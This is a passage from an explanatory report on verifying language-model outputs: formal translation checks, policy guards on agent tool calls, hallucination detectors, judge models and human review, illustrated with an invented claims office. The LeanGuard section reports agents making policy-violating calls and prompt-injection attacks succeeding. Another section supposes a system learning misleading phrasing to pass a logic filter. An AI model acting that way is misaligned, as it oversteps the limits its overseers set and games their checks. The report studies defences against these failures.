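2. Grammar software that linguists wrote by hand analyses the same sentence and lists its possible readings.
3. A fixed set of rules turns each reading into a formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the model's formula is true and the reading's formula is false, or the reverse. If there is none, the two are equivalent and the system certifies the translation.
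5. If the search covered every reading that the system can handle and none matches, the system rejects the translation. If the search was incomplete, it abstains.

Clark and Katz tested it on 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error such as a reversed implication. It classified all of them correctly, while the best language-model judge accepted half of the faulty ones.

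They then used the system in a reasoning pipeline that answered a question only if every sentence involved had a certified translation. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three standard collections of logic puzzles. A looser version that fell back on uncertified translations answered about 90% of the questions in the first collection and got 88% of those right.

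The answer rates are low largely because every sentence must pass. The sentences' chances of certification multiply together, as the chances of a correct step do in a long pipeline, so the overall chance falls as sentences are added. The puzzles also use simple, controlled English. The system's rules don't cover ordinary letters, and Clark and Katz had to adapt the rules to each collection, with some help from a language model.

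A certificate proves that the formula matches a possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. The system certified some translations of "Some A is not P" that meant "No A is P", because the grammar software allows that reading. Clark and Katz argue that accuracy rises to 100% if such cases count as genuine ambiguity. That is a fair way to score a translator, but if an office's policy says that some claimants are not eligible, a solver using the certified formula could refuse all of them.

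Their repair experiment shows that feedback can greatly increase how often a model passes a check. The model got up to three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations. When it simply tried again, 4.8% gained a certificate. Telling the model what was wrong raised this to 22.8%, and showing it the formulas for nearby readings raised it to 62.6%. In the last condition, the model had acceptable answers to copy, so the higher rate doesn't show that it understood the sentences better.

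### Checks at the point of action

Translation matters less when a person has reviewed the policy and the facts come from the office's own systems. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for customer-service agents. It intercepts each call an agent makes to other software, such as a request to refund an order, and releases the call only if a formal policy allows it. They wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs.

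The policy contains three types of rule. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The check works as follows:

allow ↔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no error occurs)

A missing or malformed fact causes an error, and the check blocks the call. Rules can also refer to past events. The claims office could require that an officer has opened the file before any payment, or that the office has not already paid for the same journey. The software records each payment on release, before the bank replies, so an agent that gets no reply can't send the payment again.

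Sankar and colleagues proved that this checking program allows a call only when the formal meaning of the policy allows it. The proof covers every possible history of events, but not the language model. The program takes the state of an order from the company's database and ignores any claim about it from the agent or in a customer's message. The policy requires a customer to confirm a refund, and the agent therefore can't satisfy that rule by claiming that the customer has confirmed it.

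They tested five models with up to 27 billion parameters on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the check, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed something. With it, they made none, and the check blocked 1,702 calls. The proof predicts zero violations because the same formal policy defines both the violations and what the check blocks. The result is evidence that the software works as designed, but it does not test whether the policy is right.

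A better test of the policy is to compare the agents' actions with the original English instructions. A judge model found a breach of those instructions in 9.7% of conversations without the check and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining cases involved requirements missing from the formal policy, and others were mistakes by the judge.

The check also lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not gone through. When the agent also received the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not clearly different from the rate without the check. Retrying a blocked call is less risky than a retry that lets a model change a date, because the agent can't edit the facts the rule tests. It has to look up the order or ask the customer.

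In a separate test with hostile instructions, the check cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The policy in this test let the guarded agents only read data, so success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telephone company's tasks, which seldom required changes to data, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of legitimate work. The amount of useful work agents can still do under such a check therefore depends heavily on which permissions the office grants.

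The proof doesn't cover every part of the system. A language model drafted the formal policy and people corrected it by hand, and the proof doesn't detect errors they missed. The proof also assumes that the database is correct and that every important action passes through the check. In the customer-service tests, another model simulated the screen where customers confirm actions, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. The check also examines only actions, not text. Attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

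For the claims office, such a check could guarantee that no payment goes out unless the register contains a matching receipt and an officer's record of the clinic's confirmation. It would have stopped the £46 payment. It could not detect whether a refusal letter gives the claimant a misleading reason.

### Sound statements that mislead

A statement can follow logically from true premises and still give readers a false impression. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this happens systematically, because people draw conclusions that formal logic doesn't. They start from one premise, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Each of these statements then follows:

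- "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." Readers infer that other countries may face a rise.
- "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%." Readers infer that they may not.
- "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Readers infer that a cut in interest rates would prevent the rise.

The last pattern could easily occur in a claims office. Suppose a claimant has shown that she travelled on 5 April, which makes her claim too late whatever else she sends. The statement "If you do not send a receipt, we will refuse your claim" is then logically true, but she will reasonably infer that a receipt would help and may spend a week looking for one.

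One of three replies that Chan and colleagues consider is to add a further test alongside logical soundness. They object that requiring statements to pass both tests would reject some that people rightly accept. For example, people infer from "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that the Fed may not raise them, though this doesn't follow in formal logic. Accepting statements that pass either test would let the misleading ones through. The objection to requiring both tests has less force in an office that can refer rejected text to an officer, since the office may tolerate some false rejections.

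Another reply is that people who want to mislead generally prefer a plain false assertion to a compound sentence. Chan and colleagues answer that an automated system could learn to write compound sentences because they pass a logical filter. In the claims office, this problem can arise without anyone intending to mislead, because a model that rewrites a letter until it passes a check may produce a misleading sentence.

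Letting readers check the logical derivation themselves may also not be enough. Chan and colleagues doubt that many people would read it or notice the problem, and a reader who asked a language model for help would again depend on a model's judgment.

They propose having a language model list what people would infer from a statement, then testing each inference with logic. For the letter about the receipt, the list might include "If I send a receipt, the office will pay", which the solver would show to be false. They have not tested the idea, and the model could omit the inference that matters or invent one that nobody would draw.

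Their argument applies to text that people read. A payment of £46 carries no implied meaning, so the argument does not affect a check on payments. For refusals, the office's staff could write sentences in advance for each condition. The solver would return every condition that failed, and software would insert the matching sentences into the letter. The late claimant would then read that her claim arrived 106 days after the journey and that the limit is 90 days.

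## How many errors can detectors and second models catch?

A record can pass every schema, rule and proof check even though the model misread its input. To catch a misreading, a pipeline has to check the content. It can sample the model repeatedly and compare the answers, compare each claim with a source, or have a second model judge the output. These checks work on almost any text, but none gives a deterministic guarantee, so their value depends on how often they pass wrong outputs and stop right ones.

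### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that guesses will often guess differently the next time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, therefore samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ. Answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, however. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, deals with this by comparing meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

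1. Sample K answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, according to an entailment model, which is a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as a probability, and compute the entropy as for the two possible dates earlier.

Suppose the claims office asks the model ten times for the date of the taxi journey. Six answers mean 4 May, in various wordings, and four mean 5 April. Grouped by meaning, the answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with zero if all ten agreed. If the model invented a different receipt number each time, there would be ten groups and an entropy of 3.3 bits. But if all ten summaries leave out the clinic's condition about sedation, the entropy is zero, so it doesn't reveal the omission.

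*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that agreement checks miss errors a model makes consistently. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, the chance that k independent samples all repeat it is qᵏ. For ten samples, that chance is about 0.1% at q = 0.5 and 60% at q = 0.95. Consistent errors are also why wrong answers remained on SimpleQA when models answered twice. Accordingly, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary wrong answers.

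Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which small models had assigned at least 95% probability, and found that more than 68% of the errors persisted through ten new samples.

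Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing at random scores 0.5. On those confident answers, agreement scored 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The spread of the model's own next-token probabilities did somewhat better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 because models confidently repeat these misconceptions. Probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal numbers, scored between 0.77 and 0.92, but an office that rents a model through an online service usually can't access those numbers.

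### Comparing claims with a source

A source check splits the output into statements, finds the relevant passages and tests whether they support each statement. In the taxi claim, nothing in either letter supports receipt number 48213, so the check should flag it even if the model repeats it consistently. The date is less clear because "04/05/2026" may mean 4 May, and a checker that accepts a possible reading as support will pass it.

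Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the source helps judges catch errors by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without it. In one example, a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the passages, the judge found no fault with this answer in three runs. When it received them, it pointed to one that gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

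Three judges without access to the source had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, so 50% is chance. With the source, the same judges scored 77.5% to 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the least accurate judge with the source scored about 19 percentage points higher than the most accurate one without it.

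Extra material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues tested one judge on 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of them faulty. They varied whether the judge also received the original article and a reference summary, a correct summary written by someone else.

| What the judge received with the summary | Faulty sentences missed | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% |
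| The article | 16% | 31% |
| The reference summary | 5% | 85% |
| The article and the reference summary | 7% | 70% |

The judge without the article missed few faults only because it flagged nearly everything. The reference summary hurt the judge's performance because two good summaries can include different facts, so a correct sentence may have no support in the reference. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped more than the source did. Balanced accuracy was 64.5% with no extra material, 85.2% with the source and 91.9% with the reference answer.

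When Kumar and colleagues supplied the source for a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. The right source lowered them to 7.5. An irrelevant source thus mainly causes false rejects, but a relevant source that contains an error causes false accepts. If the office's directory lists a clinic's old address, a check against the directory will pass the old address. Checking the recommendation against the first model's summary instead of the letters will likewise pass the mistaken claim that the clinic confirms the taxi, because the summary contains that claim.

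An LLM judge may not need the whole source. When given only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for each reported error cut false alarms by about 14%. A small entailment model can replace the judge for some tasks. In answers based on retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its performance was close to chance.

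Kumar and colleagues work for a company. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they set in advance and tested met their thresholds, but the benefit of the source held for all three judges and all eleven collections of labelled claims.

Even the judge that received the article would raise too many false alarms for a claims office to handle. If 5% of 10,000 claims are wrong, as in the invented office, a check with that judge's rates would catch 422 errors and stop 2,945 sound claims, about seven for every error caught. A higher threshold for flagging claims reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Fox and colleagues tested a judge on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error labelled by physicians. Without a source document, the judge caught 51% of the faulty texts and flagged 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, the office would catch 257 errors and stop 950 sound claims.

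### Errors that two models share

A judge model may accept an error because it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

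Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, so replacing an old judge with a better one may make its errors more like those of the model it checks. The researchers also graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared errors as correct. An office that uses a judge to estimate its error rate therefore also needs officers to grade some claims.

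Suppose the office has a second model read the same letters, and software stops any claim on which the two models' answers differ. If the second model is also wrong on half of the first model's errors (an invented figure), and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, the check misses 30% of the first model's errors.

Correlation also limits what a second check adds to a first one. Suppose each check misses a share m of errors. Let X be 1 if the first check misses an error and 0 otherwise, and define Y in the same way for the second. Each has variance m(1 − m), and their correlation is

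r = [P(both miss) − m²] / [m(1 − m)]

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 20%, the effect on the office's 500 errors would be:

| Correlation r | Both checks miss | Errors left out of 500 | Second check's miss rate on errors the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 100% |

The 60% from Helm measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both erred, so it is not a value of r. An office can estimate r only by running both checks on known errors. The correlation can also arise without shared training, because an ambiguous date or a blurred scan can mislead two models that have nothing in common.

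### A fresh context or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether errors are caught better by a review in a new conversation or by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Opus reviewed the pieces either in the original conversation or in a new one. Three models from other developers also reviewed them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

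| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 32.3% |

Every reviewer missed more than 60% of the planted errors, and no F1 score in the table differed significantly from that of the same model in a fresh context. A second pass by the original model in the same conversation had a significantly lower F1 of 21.7%, so asking a model to check again may not help.

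Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. A fresh review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have done well because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer rather than because the two reviews came from different models.

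Song's counts also give a value for r. Of the 150 errors, the original model missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and 65 were missed by both. If the two reviews were independent, they would have shared about 54 misses at those rates. The correlation is 0.31, using a version of the formula that allows unequal miss rates.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because software matched each complaint to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The software may have undercounted what the original model found, since the answer key was in Korean and most of that model's reviews in that run were in English. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. The original model had a higher F1 on code than any outside reviewer, but all the outside reviewers did better on documents, which is mildly encouraging for an office that handles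 letters.

### Different designs with the same errors

A bigger change is to replace the language-model judge with a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheap language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges applied the same written criteria to 5,003 items that people had already rated.

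The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Jev's run over the whole collection cost about six cents. The decision models are a serious alternative for routine judgments against clear criteria.

The models were much less useful for catching each other's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

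Some of these errors may come from disputed labels. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of them. Similar repetition occurred on some items where the raters agreed, so doubtful labels probably do not explain all of it.

A cheap judge can be used in a cascade, where it decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a more expensive judge. With the three cheap language models as the second stage, the best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. Voting among the judges did not reliably improve accuracy either. But the cascades typically matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

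### Omissions

A judge that checks each statement in a summary against the source can miss an omission, such as the coverage limit dropped from the simplified clause. Fox and colleagues tested how much this matters using clinical notes that language models had drafted or repaired from consultations. They removed one fact from 293 notes and added or altered content in another 202, then compared each faulty note with its correct version.

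Eight judge designs scored pairs of notes, each with one correct and one faulty version. Counting ties as half, they gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was added or altered content, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. In real use, a judge doesn't have the correct version for comparison. On single notes, the two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones.

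The researchers tried five remedies:

- Asking about completeness as well as accuracy caught more omissions but raised more false alarms.
- Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no reduced both.
- Asking eight times and combining the answers made little difference.
- Adding an instruction to report omissions doubled detection in one judge, from 13% to 26%. False alarms stayed at 12%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable.
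- Having software rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that scored best gave no reliable gain on new notes.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether the note contained each one. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that runs these as separate steps. They also found that with one of the machine-written prompts, the judge could do both steps in a single call, once the model was allowed to reason at length.

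| Method | Omissions missed | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs, scored | 92% | 6.5% | n/a |
| List and check in one call | 63% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| List and check in separate steps | 75% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a yes or no for each fact. How the pipeline combined those answers also mattered, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. The researchers therefore flagged a note if any critical fact was absent.

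For the taxi claim, the list would include "needs a taxi home" and "only on days when the clinic sedates her". A judge can then check the summary specifically for the second fact, which is missing. This should be easier with a two-page file than with a whole consultation, but it fails if the model that writes the list leaves out the condition.

The pipeline caught none of 57 omissions when the note still stated the missing fact under another heading, and the single call caught four. On real notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single call. Resetting the single call's threshold reduced its false alarms to 5%, and it then caught 32% of omissions. The pipeline was also poor at detecting invented content, so it needs a separate check against the source. Fox and colleagues' company uses judges of this kind, and the only physician who reviewed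 the judges' outputs was one of the researchers.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that the wording of the prompt can matter much more. They removed steps from short written explanations of moral judgments about pictures, and asked models to find the fault. The models caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that named the possible types of error, and flagged 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound explanations.

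These results don't directly contradict Fox and colleagues', because the texts were shorter and the false-alarm rate was twice what Fox and colleagues would accept. Park and colleagues also found that repeating the question helped little. When they asked the model about each explanation five times, it identified every contradiction every time but found only 42% of the omissions at least once.

### When a second model is worth its cost

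The model's fee is often a small part of the cost, because someone has to deal with every claim it stops. Suppose a judge misses 20% of errors, stops 5% of sound claims and costs 5p per claim, and each stopped claim takes £5 of an officer's time (all invented figures). Over the office's 10,000 claims, it would catch 400 errors and stop 475 sound claims. The total cost would be £4,875, of which the model's fee is £500.

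A second judge with the same rates would then check only the claims that the first one passed. If the two judges' false alarms are independent, the costs are:

| Check | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 400 | £12 |
| Second judge, r = 0 | 80 | £39 |
| Second judge, r = 0.5 | 40 | £73 |

The first judge is worthwhile if an average error does more than £12 of harm. If the second judge tends to miss the same errors as the first, the threshold for adding it is £73. That might rule out a second judge for small bus fares but justify one for refusals that could make a patient miss treatment.

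The evidence suggests spending money on the judge's input before paying for a more capable judge. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, supplying the source raised balanced accuracy by about 20 points, while changing the judge made a difference of about two. Song found that two weaker reviewers scored slightly better without the original request, but many of the planted errors in that study were visible in the work itself. Errors in a claim are usually visible only to a judge that also has the letters.

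It is also reasonable to choose a judge from another developer. Song's result for mixed pairs supports this, and Fox and colleagues found that a Gemini judge caught about 20% of omissions in a single call, with false alarms below 4%. None of their eight original designs, which all used a GPT model, came close to that combination. The Gemini judge also had more room to reason, so the change of developer may not be the only cause. The office would learn more from testing a judge on its own known errors than from knowing which model it is.

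Feedback from a second model can make the first model's work worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to tasks with several stated requirements. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. Revision based on feedback from a judge that had not been given the task lowered this to 70%, while a bare instruction to revise raised it to 87% and an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. If the office's judge hasn't been given the clinic's letter, sending its feedback to the first model could therefore turn a correct record into a wrong one.

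## Does human review catch what the software misses?

Human reviewers catch some errors that software misses, but in several experiments with planted errors they missed more than half. Unlike a judge model, an officer in the claims office can telephone the clinic and ask whether it sedated the woman on the day of her journey. But she will call only if she doubts the recommendation, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, makes that doubt less likely.

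Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review describes it as plausible that language models make the bias more likely, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but cites no direct test.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short descriptions. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations.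 For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations on three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
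|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the second group also had sound advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point average loss implies a loss of about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors probably never saw the planted errors. The trial was also small. Its results cover 44 participants, although its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled.

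### Wrong information or automation bias?

These results have a simpler explanation than automation bias. Wrong information tends to lower anyone's score, and a misprinted textbook or a colleague's mistaken note might have done just as much harm. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice.

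A trial that separated these effects would need at least four groups. Suppose they scored as follows (all invented figures):

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Correct, from a language model | 85% |
| Wrong, from a language model | 65% |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 68% |

Wrong advice from the model would then lower the doctors' scores by 10 points compared with no advice, and only 3 of those points would be due to the advice coming from a machine. The doctors should also record a diagnosis before they see any advice, and software should log which test results they open. Dropping a correct diagnosis without opening the results that support it is much better evidence of automation bias than a low score.

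An earlier imaging study used part of this design. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Bad AI advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than no advice, though these results don't show whether bad advice from a person would do less damage.

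Wrong recommendations weaken the claims office's review under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If officers trust machines too much, a reminder of the model's error rate might help. If they would believe the same statement from anyone, they need to see the clinic's letter.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

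| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy can't be applied directly to ordinary work, because 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong and the product was simulated.

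### Approving a draft

Many reviewers approve text that a model has already written, which is a different task from making a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues simulated this kind of review in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

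Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages was missed by at least 65% of the physicians reviewing them, and that 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average physician's miss rate at about two-thirds. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

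If officers missed errors at the same rate, about 333 of the invented office's 500 wrong recommendations would remain after a review of every claim. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. When 13 of 20 people miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 41% to 85%. The physicians also knew that no patient would receive the replies. None of them wrote replies without a draft for comparison, so some might have missed the signs of a blood clot anyway.

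Staff may also use such drafts less readily at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts their system produced. Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, but the usage rate doesn't measure how carefully staff read the drafts they used.

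There is evidence that human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Those people may have had an easier task than Biro's physicians, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd and a clinician who was in the room can remember what the patient said. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard for people to detect, as they are for judge models.

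Doctors' own reports suggest that their correction habits vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used software of this kind. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Doctors can't report errors they missed, so the survey can't provide a miss rate.

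*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied from a chatbot in a trial with real patients. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply paste in the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence that they would catch an error. If the chatbot was usually right, doctors who agreed with it too readily would have written much the same notes as doctors who reasoned for themselves.

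### Warnings and explanations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether warnings could help. In the study, 72 doctors trained in using AI evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Both groups could see the same recommendations, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

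Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. Because the cues always appeared together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

The traffic light also gave doctors information about the case, so they may have scored higher by deferring to it, without examining the recommendation any more closely. Researchers could help test this by showing some doctors a green light on a wrong recommendation. This matters to an office whose second model shares errors with the first, because a mistaken green light could make an officer more confident in a wrong payment.

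Showing reviewers a model's explanations has had mixed results. In the earlier imaging study, adding explanations to the biased model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. In the experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with output from a language model. Their accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

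That last result is a mild warning for an office that plans to show officers a list of possible dates. Two readings of a date are much easier to compare than several diagnoses, but the office could still try both formats on old claims and count the errors.

### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

Reviewers who have the means to check an answer may not use them well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged a model's answers outside their own expertise. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

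In one study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

In a second study, participants read long answers from the same model and could research them online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

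It is easy to see why help with wrong answers may not improve the total. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she spoils. Accuracy after review is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c

This exceeds q only when c/f is greater than q/(1 − q). With a model that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she spoils right ones. In the claims office, where 95% of recommendations are right, the ratio is 19. An officer who corrects 60% of the wrong recommendations would lower overall accuracy if she spoiled more than about 3.2% of the right ones. (The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are.)

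Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking with a model did better than either people or models alone. On factual questions, participants who continued past one exchange were less likely to be right. That may be because people spent longer on harder questions, but the researchers suggest that some of the benefit of working with a model may have come from people answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting the model's answer. They expect that benefit to shrink as models' knowledge grows.

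A claims officer can still add knowledge that the model lacks, by asking the claimant and the clinic.

### Failures of review in court

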